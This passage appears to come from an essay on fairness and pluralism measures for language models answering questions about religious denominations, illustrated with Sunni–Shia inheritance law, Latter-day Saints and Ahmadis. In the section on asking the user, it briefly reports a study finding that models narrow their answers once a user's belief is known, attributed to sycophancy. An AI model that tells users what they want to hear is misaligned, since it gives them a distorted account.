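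"Fairness Through Awareness" argues that d, its measure of how similar two people are for a given task, should be public and open to revision. An AI company could apply this by publishing a list of the differences between users that its model may take into account. For example, a user's school of religious law could affect which ruling the model reports, but not how politely or thoroughly it answers.

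### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

X is what the decision-maker knows about a person who belongs to group a. The left side is the probability of decision y for that person, and the right side is the probability of the same decision if the person had belonged to group a′. Background factors that don't depend on the group stay the same.

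Calculating the right side requires a theory of what causes what. In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the surcharge is unfair to them. The insurer can't work this out from the colour of the cars alone.

For language models, a swap test is a rough substitute. Researchers change the denomination in a prompt and compare the replies, much as Israelsen and colleagues reversed each pair of religions in the conversion study. It is rough because a person raised in another denomination would probably also use different words and ask different questions.

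Counterfactual fairness would forbid a correct answer about inheritance, because the daughter's share depends on the family's school. Kusner and his co-authors accept a similar result for loans. If group membership affects who defaults, perhaps because employers discriminate, they don't want lenders to base decisions directly on who would default. But a user's school doesn't distort the answer about inheritance, and the user needs an answer that takes it into account.

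Kusner and his co-authors also mention path-specific versions of their measure, which let group membership affect a decision in some ways but not others. A version for chatbots could let a user's denomination change the ruling the chatbot gives, but not its tone, the quality of its explanation or its willingness to help.

### Subgroup fairness

A model can treat large groups equally and still fail smaller groups within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that approves only black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. Similarly, a chatbot could be accurate for Sunnis who write in Arabic and Shia who write in English, but wrong for everyone else. Tests by branch or language alone could miss this.

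Kearns and his co-authors therefore check every subgroup in a large, defined collection. For each subgroup g, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay within a limit, γ:

Pr(g) × |overall rate − rate for g| ≤ γ

If the chatbot always gives the Sunni answer, the result for Shia users is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. For a denomination that makes up 1% of users and never gets its own answer, the result is below 0.01. If γ is 0.05, the test would detect the neglect of Shia users but not of the smaller denomination.

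Weighting groups by size makes sense when researchers sample real users, because they have little data on small groups. But a test of what a model knows doesn't have that problem, because researchers can ask 200 questions about Ibadi law and 200 about Hanafi law, however many followers each school has.

The list of subgroups also needs limits. As Kearns and his co-authors point out, any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. Researchers have to choose which denominations to compare, and that choice can change the result.

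### Labelling the answer or asking the user

The chatbot in the inheritance example can't serve everyone because it gives one unlabelled answer and doesn't know who is asking. Changing either condition removes the trade-off.

If the chatbot gives both answers with labels, it can serve every user, whatever the mix of Sunnis and Shia. "Under Sunni law she gets half and her uncle gets the rest; under Shia (Ja'fari) law she gets everything" is 19 words long, compared with nine for "She gets half and her uncle gets the rest." The length depends on the number of different answers rather than the number of schools, so the four Sunni schools, which agree here, need only one label. A question with five different answers would need a longer list that is harder to use.

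Asking users which denomination they follow before answering keeps the final answer short, but it can fail those who don't reply. Suppose every Sunni replies but only 60% of Shia do, and the chatbot gives the Sunni answer to anyone who doesn't. Overall, 94% of users get the answer for their own denomination, but only 60% of Shia do. If the chatbot instead gives non-repliers both answers, labelled by denomination, every user gets the right one. These figures assume that the chatbot can state both denominations' law correctly, which seems optimistic given existing tests.

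Models can also give narrower answers once they have learned a user's beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' open-ended answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions. It found that models covered less of that range when the prompt revealed the user's belief, which it attributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that has learned a user is Shia may therefore need an explicit instruction to keep mentioning disagreements.

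### When the measures conflict

A dispute about an American criminal-justice tool called COMPAS showed that a program can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another. COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

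Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

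Chouldechova showed a closely related conflict with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates high-risk. In the equation, p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% for both groups, the equation gives an FPR of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

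The same conflict arises when a model guesses a user's denomination. Suppose one country is 90% Shia and another is 10% Shia, with Sunnis making up the rest. In both, the model identifies 90% of Shia users, and 95% of the users it classifies as Shia are Shia. By Chouldechova's equation, it will mistake 43% of Sunnis in the mostly Shia country for Shia, but only about 0.5% in the other. The model's Shia classifications are therefore equally reliable in both countries, but it misclassifies Sunnis far more often where they are the minority. Asking users their denomination avoids this, because accurate replies come close to perfect prediction.

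Suppose researchers ask a model whether various acts are permissible according to two schools, and one school permits more of them than the other. As long as the model makes mistakes, its "permissible" answers can't be equally reliable for both schools if its error rates for the two are also equal. This conflict need not last, because a model could learn the schools' established rulings from books, whereas nobody can look up in advance whether a defendant will reoffend.

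The theorems don't apply to which doctrine is true, because they require each case to have a correct label. Sunnis and Shia don't agree on the correct label for who should have succeeded Muhammad, so researchers can't calculate the measures for that question, and the measures can't conflict on it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Some researchers have looked for standards that don't need a single correct answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect many views:

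- Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully answering from a perspective that someone specifies.
- Distributional pluralism means matching a population, by giving each answer as often as its members do.

On the inheritance question, a model would show the range by giving both shares, each with its label. It would be steerable if it gave the Ja'fari share when asked for Ja'fari law. To match the population in the example, it would answer "half" 85% of the time.

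Matching a population's distribution of opinions is a poor aim when someone wants to know their own religious law. A Shia user who gets a Sunni answer isn't helped by another user getting the Shia one. Sorensen and his co-authors recommend this kind of pluralism mainly for simulating groups, such as when trying out a survey, and they ask whose distribution a general chatbot should match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes the distribution of opinions, so copying that distribution may reproduce existing exclusions. For example, if a government had suppressed a denomination for decades, a model that matched the country's population would rarely give that denomination's answers.

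Showing the range of reasonable answers requires deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and his co-authors include answers that have suggestive evidence or that "significant swaths of the population" accept. The Shia answer would qualify with the support of 15% of Muslims, but an Ibadi one with 1% might not. Sorensen and his co-authors also count an answer as correct if an overwhelming majority of people "across various backgrounds" would agree with it. Without the condition about backgrounds, a view held by nine in ten Muslims could count as the correct one. A range that is too wide, however, creates false balance.

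### Tests of pluralism

The most direct test of whether models show the range of views is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Participants wrote their own views, rated how well eight models' answers represented those views, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

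The eight models covered between 35% and 41% of views on average. Combining the best answers from all eight would have covered only 69%. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark has two scores. The main score gives each view equal weight, so the inheritance answer would get 0.5 if it satisfied only Sunnis. The other weights views by how many people hold them, so the same answer would get 0.85. Equal weighting is more useful for detecting the neglect of a minority.

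A similar test would suit denominations because it lets people judge whether an answer represents them. Shia participants, for example, could say whether they recognise a description of Shia law. But their ratings could not replace a check for accuracy, because some believers may give a low rating to any answer that includes other views, and others may not know their own school's ruling.

Tests of distributional pluralism usually compare a model's answers with survey results. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,088 survey questions, some of them about religion, and the distribution of answers to them in various countries. A model can closely match a country's overall answers and still be badly wrong about groups within it, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show with a hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two groups are the same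 size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong by 60 points about each group but gets the overall figure of 50% right. Similarly, in a country divided equally between Sunnis and Shia, a model could attribute each branch's opinions to the other and still get a perfect score.

A small overall error can still leave a group out entirely. A common measure of error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the inheritance example, always giving the Sunni answer never serves a Shia user, yet it scores better (0.15 away from the population) than giving each answer half the time (0.35 away).

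For steerable pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring whether an instruction brings a model closer to evidence about the relevant group, since a change in its answers could simply reflect a stereotype:

Improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

A score based on the distance between a model's answers and a group's opinions also depends on which group is chosen. In the test by Maheshwari and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of Sunni answers fell from 54.1% by default to 9.1% for a user from Iran. If 10% of Iranians were Sunni and everyone preferred their own branch's answers, the model's total variation distance from Iranian opinion would fall from 0.441 to 0.009, which is almost perfect. The score would not show that Iran's Sunni minority now gets the answers it prefers much less often.

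A good test of steering also includes questions on which the groups agree. Sunnis and Shia both face Mecca in prayer, so a model that changed its answer about the direction of prayer for a Shia user would be wrong.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research available by October 2026 and found four studies meeting their criteria that examined whether models show the range of views on a question. All four looked at the range across a whole population rather than within particular countries or subgroups. Testing whether models show the range of views among Muslims, as Muslims themselves describe it, would help fill that gap.

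### Choosing a measure for each kind of question

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that general-purpose language models can't satisfy formal fairness measures across all their uses, because requirements differ between populations and tasks. That is a reason to match the measure to the question. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so a formula alone can't justify the choice of measure.

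Equal error rates and calibration suit factual questions, because the correct answer is the same for every user. Researchers could collect true and false historical and medical claims made by several churches. A fair model would confirm the true ones and reject the false ones equally reliably for each church. Demographic parity would be a mistake here, because if one church makes more false claims than another, an accurate model will reject more of its claims.

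Equal error rates also suit questions about what a particular denomination teaches. An answer counts as correct if it matches that denomination's own teaching. As with warnings about harm, researchers should publish the error rate for each denomination as well as the gap between them.

When the question names no denomination, the model should show the range of positions. Wu and Bodhwani propose two scores for measuring this. Coverage is the share of real positions that an answer includes, and validity is the share of positions in the answer that are real. Suppose a chatbot says that the daughter gets half under Sunni law and two-thirds under Ja'fari law. It includes one of the two real positions, and one of its two claims is real, so it scores 50% on both. Without the validity score, a model could invent extra positions without lowering its score.

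Personal advice has no single correct answer, even within one denomination. Steerability is a good starting point, because a Catholic who asks for Catholic advice should get it. A swap test can then check whether the model is equally warm, thorough and willing to help when the denomination changes. But some differences in advice are justified, so the test also needs a public list of the factors that can justify them, modelled on Dwork and her co-authors' proposal. If the list includes "how the group treats people who leave", a model may warn a would-be Jehovah's Witness about shunning without giving a would-be Methodist the same warning. It must not be colder towards the Witness, and Witnesses who think the list is unfair can say which item they would remove.

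## Who counts as a denomination, and who sets the standard

Every fairness test compares groups, so a researcher has to list the groups first. The four Sunni schools are easy to list because all four are accepted as Sunni. But Latter-day Saints consider themselves Christians and many other churches disagree, so a researcher who doesn't classify them as Christian has taken a side before testing a model. The standard of evaluation, meaning the answers a benchmark scores a model against, raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide whose teaching gets the highest score.

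### Latter-day Saints and the Nicene Creed

Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants accept the Nicene Creed, which bishops adopted in 325 and expanded in 381. According to the creed, the Son is of one substance with the Father. Latter-day Saints believe that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are three separate beings united in purpose. According to *Doctrine and Covenants*, one of their books of scripture, the Father has a body of flesh and bones "as tangible as man's".

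In June 2001 the Vatican's doctrinal office ruled that Latter-day Saint baptisms are not valid. The Catholic Church accepts baptisms from most Protestant churches, so the ruling treats Latter-day Saints as further from Catholicism than Baptists. A year earlier, the United Methodist Church had adopted guidelines that call for baptizing converts from the Latter-day Saints.

In its essay *Are "Mormons" Christian?*, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints lists the usual reasons for not counting its members as Christians: they reject the creeds written after the New Testament, their church doesn't descend from an older one, and they have scripture besides the Bible. The church replies that its members worship Jesus Christ as the Son of God and their saviour. Jeffrey Holland, one of its apostles, argued in a 2007 sermon that the first Christians knew nothing of a fourth-century creed.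 Defenders of the creed answer that it only spells out what the first Christians already believed.

Latter-day Saints also reject other churches' baptisms, and Joseph Smith reported a vision in which he was told that all those churches' creeds were an "abomination". Yet Latter-day Saints call Catholics and Baptists Christians.

Latter-day Saints regard themselves as Christians, but many other churches disagree because Latter-day Saints reject the Nicene doctrine of the Trinity. A chatbot can report this dispute, but benchmark designers must either put the group under some heading or leave it out.

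In the conversion study, Israelsen and colleagues put Catholics, Evangelicals and Mainline Protestants under "Christian", but put Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses under "Minority religions" with Baha'is. They took their Christian categories from a Pew survey that counts Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses as Christian. Hostility probably doesn't explain the grouping, since five of the six researchers work at a university that belongs to the Latter-day Saints' church. They may have chosen the heading only because they wanted to include "less represented groups". But anyone who averages the study's three "Christian" groups to measure how models treat Christians will leave out Jehovah's Witnesses, whom the models disfavoured on average.

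### Ahmadis and Pakistan's constitution

Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded the Ahmadiyya movement in Punjab in 1889. Most Ahmadis regard him as the promised Messiah and as a prophet subordinate to Muhammad. A smaller branch, based in Lahore, regards him only as a reformer.

In September 1974 Pakistan's parliament unanimously amended the constitution to exclude both branches of the Ahmadiyya movement from Islam. Under the new Article 260(3), anyone who doubts the "absolute and unqualified finality" of Muhammad's prophethood, or who accepts a later claimant as a prophet or religious reformer, "is not a Muslim for the purposes of the Constitution or law". The clause about reformers covers the Lahore branch, even though it agrees with Sunnis that no prophet came after Muhammad. A change to Article 106 named both branches among the country's religious minorities.

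Ahmadis had put their case to the National Assembly that summer in a written statement, the *Mahzarnama*. They argued that no parliament has the authority to decide a person's religion. They also cited a saying of Muhammad that a person is a Muslim if they pray as Muslims do, face Mecca and eat the meat Muslims slaughter.

Ahmadis accept the Quran's description of Muhammad as "the Seal of the Prophets". They take it to mean that he was the greatest prophet and the last to bring a new law, which allows for later prophets subordinate to him. They add that most Muslims expect Jesus, a prophet, to return before the end of the world. Sunni scholars reply that Jesus became a prophet long before Muhammad, so his return would not add a new one.

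Pakistan's constitution classifies Ahmadis as a non-Muslim minority, but whether they are Muslim is contested as a religious question. A model that calls them non-Muslim without adding "under Pakistan's constitution" is making a contested religious claim instead of reporting the law. A researcher who copies a list of Muslim groups from Pakistani official statistics makes the same mistake, but it is harder to notice because the list just leaves Ahmadis out.

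### The eight schools of the Amman Message

The best-known attempt to agree on a list of Muslim groups came from Jordan, where King Abdullah II issued the Amman Message in 2004. In July 2005, about 200 scholars from some 50 countries met in Amman and endorsed three points. Under the first, anyone who follows one of eight schools of law is a Muslim, and nobody may declare them an apostate. The eight are the four Sunni schools, the Ja'fari and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam, the Ibadi school, and the Zahiri school, which has very few followers today.

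The list does not name the Ismailis, a Shia community led by the Aga Khan. The Aga Khan placed them within it by writing to the conference that his community had historically adhered to the Ja'fari school and others close to it.

Ahmadis could not do so as easily. The scholars also protected any group that accepts the basic beliefs and duties of Islam and does not deny a "necessarily self-evident tenet of religion". Ahmadis believe they meet these conditions, but most Sunni scholars count the finality of Muhammad's prophethood as such a tenet.

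The Amman list has an advantage for developers over a list an AI company might write, because Sunni, Shia and Ibadi scholars all signed it. But the scholars wrote it to stop Muslims from condemning one another as unbelievers, and it works badly as an outline for an answer about Islam. If each school got equal space, the Zahiris would get as much as the Hanafis, who number in the hundreds of millions.

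### How splitting a group changes its share

Suppose a chatbot divides an answer equally among Catholics, Orthodox Christians and Protestants. A Lutheran objects that Lutherans, Baptists and Pentecostals disagree about baptism and should be listed separately. With five groups on the list, the Protestant share of the answer rises from one third to three fifths, even though no Christian has changed church and the chatbot still gives each group an equal share.

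If each group gets an equal share, and Protestants count as m groups beside one Catholic and one Orthodox group, Protestants get m/(m + 2) of the total, or 80% with eight groups. Catholics can't increase their share this way because they belong to one body under one pope. Equal shares therefore favor branches that have divided.

An alternative is to divide the answer among the main branches first and then within each branch. Splitting Protestants into more denominations then no longer changes the Catholic share, but each group's share depends heavily on its place in the scheme. The table shows the shares under five lists.

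| List | Catholic | Orthodox | Lutheran, Baptist and Pentecostal combined | Latter-day Saint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three branches | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Five groups with equal shares | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Three branches, with Protestants sharing theirs | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Latter-day Saints as a fourth branch | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Latter-day Saints as a fourth Protestant group | 33% | 33% | 25% | 8% |

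Latter-day Saints get a quarter of the answer, a twelfth of it or nothing, depending on a classification that they and other churches dispute.

Voting theorists face a similar problem. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a good voting rule should be "independent of clones", so that a party can't win or lose an election by running several nearly identical candidates. Giving each denomination an equal share of the answer fails a similar test, because Protestants would get a larger total share if a researcher divided them into more denominations. Basing shares on the number of believers avoids this, but it gives the largest group most of the answer on every question.

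The same effect occurs in reverse in Islam. If the list has two entries, Sunni and Shia, each branch gets half. If the eight Amman schools get equal shares instead, the Shia share falls to a quarter, and the Sunni share rises to five eighths if the Zahiris count as Sunni.

Splitting a religion into denominations can also change test scores. In the conversion study, each group's joining score is an average over users from the 13 other groups. For Buddhists, for example, three of those 13 are under the "Christian" heading. Israelsen and colleagues left out Orthodox and historically Black Protestant Christians to keep that number down. Suppose a model scores 5 when a user from any group under that heading is drawn to Buddhism and 3 when anyone else is. Its joining score for Buddhism is (3 × 5 + 10 × 3)/13, or 3.46. With the two omitted groups included, the score would be (5 × 5 + 10 × 3)/15,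 or 3.67, although the model behaves identically. Leaving the groups out limited this effect, but the study therefore has no scores for Orthodox Christians, who number more than 200 million, while it has a full set for the far smaller Baha'i Faith.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by publishing results for each group and each pair, not just averages. Chatbots can often avoid it by organising an answer around positions rather than denominations. There are two main positions on whether to baptise babies, for example, however many groups Protestants are divided into. On the Eucharist, Protestants hold several distinct views, so they will take up more of the answer than Catholics. This isn't unfair to Catholics, because four views take more sentences to explain than one. The problem remains for a general introduction to Christianity, where no single question determines the positions.

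### Christian benchmarks

The Gospel Coalition published a scoring scale in 2025 that gave the highest marks only to answers consistent with its own Protestant teaching. Scholars graded answers to seven common questions, such as "What Is the Gospel?" and "Is the Bible Reliable?", out of 100. An answer needed at least 65 to count as broadly in line with the Nicene Creed. To reach 80, it also had to match the organisation's own statement of belief and "other historic Protestant creeds and confessions".

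Because of how the scale is designed, an answer that a Catholic bishop would approve could score no higher than 79. Protestant confessions teach that God accepts sinners through faith alone, a formula the Council of Trent condemned in 1547. A model that explained the gospel as the Catholic catechism does would fall in the Nicene band, and it would have to give a less Catholic answer to reach the top band. The Gospel Coalition also writes that every platform can earn 100 if the prompt asks for consistency with the Nicene Creed and a named tradition. That is hard to reconcile with the scale if the named tradition is Catholicism.

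The organisation calls its seven graders diverse, and they come from several fields, including classics and New Testament studies. Their listed posts include ones at a Presbyterian seminary, an evangelical theology school and a Presbyterian church in Memphis, but none at a Catholic or Orthodox institution.

The top band made little difference to the 2025 averages, because most were below even the lower band. "What Is the Gospel?" averaged 66 across the seven platforms, and no other question averaged above 57. The bias in the scale will matter more as models improve. A developer who trained a model to raise its score from 70 to 90 would be moving it from beliefs that most Christians share towards those of one branch, even though the test is called the "AI Christian Benchmark". Under principled pluralism, which the same organisation promotes, models need only express what a religion's adherents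 agree on, so a scale that fits it would award full marks at the Nicene level.

The 2026 edition, by Graham and Noble, covers 46 models and adds scores for ethics, Bible knowledge and behaviour that encourages emotional attachment. The 65 and 80 thresholds do not appear in its ten headline findings, so a theology score may not mean the same in both years.

The ethics scores raise similar questions. Graham and Noble report that the scores vary enormously from one of the Ten Commandments to another, but churches number the commandments differently. For Catholics and Lutherans the sixth forbids adultery, and for Orthodox Christians and most other Protestants it forbids murder. Labeling each commandment would easily fix this. The finding that Silicon Valley's models depart sharply from "Christian sexual ethics" is a harder case, because a model can depart from one church's teaching by agreeing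 with another's. The Catholic Church forbids contraception, which most Protestant churches allow, and the Episcopal Church marries same-sex couples, which Southern Baptists reject.

Gloo, a company that sells AI to churches, tried to avoid such disputes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. The paper defines "Christian" as a framework shared across major traditions that accepts the Bible as true, and relies on Scripture and the historic creeds to avoid privileging "narrow doctrinal distinctions or denominational debates".

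This definition is fairer to Catholics than The Gospel Coalition's top band, but it still draws a boundary, since Latter-day Saints accept the Bible, with a reservation about translation, but reject the creeds. Christians also differ on what the Bible contains. Catholic Bibles have 73 books, and most Protestant ones have 66. Because the benchmark leaves out denominational debates, it can't detect bias between denominations. For example, a model could misstate Catholic teaching on confession every time without lowering its score if no question covered it.

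A language model playing a Christian expert scores the answers, with a different expert for each area of life. Because each area has only one judge, the benchmark cannot record that a Catholic and a Baptist would score the same reply differently.

Skytland and colleagues report that 20 models scored about 17 points lower by the Christian criteria than by general ones, and 31 points lower on faith. They take this as evidence that models default to "Procedural Secularism", a style that avoids theological commitments and favours personal autonomy. But the questions were the same under both sets of criteria, and as they explain, the difference comes from how the judges interpreted the answers. Any more specific standard would probably lower the scores, and marking the same answers by Shia or Orthodox Jewish criteria might well produce a similar drop. The 17-point difference therefore shows that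 general-purpose answers aren't distinctively Christian, which few people would have doubted.

All four lead researchers work at Gloo, which sells Christian AI and so benefits from a finding that ordinary AI isn't Christian enough. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason for churches from more than one branch of Christianity, with no financial interest in the result, to check the criteria.

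### A Muslim benchmark with a Sunni standard

IslamTrust, a benchmark for how well models align with Islamic values, scores them against an ethical consensus of the Sunni schools. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing between Hanafis and Malikis, and on many subjects, such as honesty or care for parents, a Shia reader would give the same answers. On others, the benchmark would penalise a model for accurately describing Shia law. For example, Ja'fari law, which most Shia follow, permits fixed-term marriage, but all four Sunni schools forbid it.

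The simplest remedy is a more accurate title. The same questions would mislead nobody if they were called a "Sunni ethics benchmark", and a "Protestant benchmark" could fairly put Protestant confessions at the top of its scale. The title matters because developers choose benchmarks by name, and a team that wants its model to do better on "Islam" may never read how the answers were marked.

CEFE-AI's AllFaith benchmark covers many religions. Its questions come from ChatGPT transcripts and contributors from faith communities, according to Baylor University. Both sources are skewed, because the transcripts over-represent ChatGPT users and contributors come most readily from communities with the staff and interest to organise them.

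### Groups that official figures leave out

OpenAI's figures on religious requests cover five religions. The shares that Christian Today reported add up to 86%, which leaves about 14% of 70 million requests a week, or nearly 10 million. That is about twice the number for Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism together. Some of the remaining requests may concern religion in general, but they must also include those about Sikhism, the Baha'i Faith and every other unlisted religion.

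Modern Pagans have no line either, as Tejeda y Moreno complained. He has a stake in the matter as National First Officer of the Covenant of the Goddess, according to The Wild Hunt's *Study Reports AI-Generated Books Flood Witchcraft and Religious Publishing*. The Covenant is an association of witches and Pagans that has issued its own statement of concern about AI in spiritual practice.

The complaint is still reasonable. A classifier could easily file a request about Samhain, a Pagan festival on 31 October, under Halloween, and one about a spell under fiction. If it has no category for Pagans, or recognises them only when they use the word "Pagan", it will undercount them, and the low count will look like a reason not to give them a category.

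### Whom the companies consult

AI companies have begun asking religious leaders for advice on how models should behave, which gives the people they invite some influence over the standard. Associated Press reporter Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, found little public scrutiny of what the companies think religion is or what they hope to get from it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Calculating such an average requires a list of groups and a weight for each, and the example of the divided Protestants shows how much the result depends on both.

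Anthropic said in May that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from "more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups", and that it hoped to consult more widely. It did not name the groups, so readers can't tell from the number whether Sunnis, Shia and Ibadis were each included or there was a single Muslim delegation. The names would also help readers judge Anthropic's statement that the work "isn't about aligning our models with any one tradition's worldview".

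Some evidence suggests that the meetings are serious. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, attended one at Anthropic that included Christians from different denominations. Staff explained the models in plain terms, and the visitors responded. Subjects ranged from souls to whether eight-year-olds should use chatbots to learn to read. The rigour impressed Sullivan, more than it had in her conversations with other companies. She is well placed to compare them, though people who weren't invited might have a different view.

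Clergy have also met among themselves. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) describes a group of them gathering at the University of San Francisco to talk about AI in secret. Privacy can make people more candid, but it prevents members of a denomination from learning what anyone said in their name.

Some denominations are much easier to consult than others. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, which can state Catholic doctrine with authority. Sunni Islam has no equivalent office. A president of the Southern Baptist Convention can't bind any congregation, and many Pagans belong to no organisation. A company that looks for official representatives will get the clearest answers from centralised churches. It will also hear more from leaders than from members, whose views can differ. In a 2024 Pew survey, more than eight in ten American Catholics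 said their church should allow contraception.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan whom Fauria interviewed, objects to treating religion as a "rule book" from which a company can extract moral principles. That idea suits religions built around scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. The same could happen within a religion. A company that asks for rules will get fuller answers from a Ja'fari jurist than from a Sufi who cares most about devotion or a Quaker meeting that avoids fixed rules.

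Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, points out that people now called Hindus and Buddhists did not see their traditions as clearly bounded before European scholars arrived. "All these categories were not native," she told Fauria. On her account, appointing a representative for "Hinduism" already adopts an outsider's category, and that representative has to speak for worshippers of Vishnu, Shiva and the Goddess who may not share a scripture or a founder.

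Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, fears that AI "just throws it all together" and loses what defines each tradition. The same problem arises in Islamic law, where combining two schools' rules can produce a prayer that neither school accepts. Consulting more people wouldn't solve this if the AI company then blended their advice. The company would have to record who gave which advice.

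### Four rules for drawing up a list

Developers and researchers could decide who belongs on a list in at least four ways. The table applies each to the two disputed groups.

| Rule | Are Latter-day Saints Christian? | Are Ahmadis Muslim? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Yes | Yes | Any group can claim a name |
| Recognition by others | No, for many churches | No, for most Muslim authorities | Rivals get a veto |
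| Size | Large enough to list | Depends on whose count | Small groups disappear |
| Scholarly classification | Usually yes | Usually yes | Scholars disagree and revise |

Self-identification respects people's own account of their faith, and it would count Ahmadis as Muslims despite the parliamentary vote that declared them non-Muslim. Its hardest case is Messianic Judaism, whose followers believe that Jesus is the Messiah and call their religion Judaism. Orthodox, Conservative and Reform Jews all reject that description. A chatbot that listed Messianic Judaism as a fourth Jewish denomination without mentioning this would mislead readers. The rule also doesn't help classify people who claim no denomination, such as the many Muslims who call themselves "just a Muslim".

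Requiring recognition by others in the same religion would keep Messianic Judaism off the list, but someone would first have to decide whose recognition counts. Two Pakistani judges faced this problem while investigating anti-Ahmadi riots. They asked leading clerics to define a Muslim and reported in 1954 that "no two learned divines are agreed on this fundamental". They wrote that if they adopted one cleric's definition, they would be Muslims according to him but unbelievers according to all the others. Applied strictly, the rule could leave no denominations on the list, since some hardline Sunnis do not recognize Shia and some fundamentalist Protestants do not recognize Catholics.

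A denomination's size is hard to measure objectively. The Latter-day Saints' church reports more than 17 million members, including many who no longer attend. Pakistan's 2023 census recorded roughly 160,000 Ahmadis, but other estimates are several times higher, and Ahmadis have good reason to hide their faith from officials. A size threshold would therefore penalise a group for being persecuted. Size is a reasonable basis for deciding how much space a group gets in a short introduction, but not for deciding whether its members are Christians or Muslims.

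Scholars of religion describe groups' beliefs and origins without judging who is right, so they usually class Latter-day Saints as Christians and Ahmadis as Muslims. But the historian Jan Shipps argued in *Mormonism* (1985) that the Latter-day Saints had founded a new religious tradition, related to older Christianity much as early Christianity was to Judaism. And if Masuzawa is right, scholars helped create some of the categories they now apply.

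Each rule fails in some cases, so it makes sense to use them for different purposes. In an answer, the model should describe a group as the group describes itself, and attribute any serious objection to those who make it. This approach works for all the hard cases. "Messianic Jews consider their faith a form of Judaism, but the main Jewish denominations regard it as Christianity" is as fair as the equivalent sentence about Latter-day Saints, and neither requires the model to decide who belongs to the religion.

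Researchers building a benchmark can't hedge in this way. Their best starting point is scholarly classification, provided that they publish their list and the reasons for it. They should then calculate the results both with and without the disputed groups. If models treat Christian denominations evenly when Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses are off the list but unevenly when they are on it, the paper should report both results, because a reader who saw only one would be relying on the researchers' view of who is a Christian.

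## What courts have learned from keeping states neutral between churches

A law, like a list of denominations, can unintentionally favour one church. Courts have long dealt with this problem, because churches disagree over taxes, buildings and official recognition as well as doctrine. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids the government to establish a religion or stop people from practising theirs. Judges have drawn two rules from it that could also guide a model's answers. The government may not prefer one denomination to another, and courts may not decide which side of a religious dispute has the correct doctrine.

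### Rules that favour a church without naming it

Until 1978, Minnesota's charity fundraising law exempted every religious organisation from registering with the state and filing detailed annual accounts. That year the state limited the exemption to those that got more than half of their contributions from members or affiliated organisations. It then told the Unification Church, whose members raised money door to door and in public places, that it had to register.

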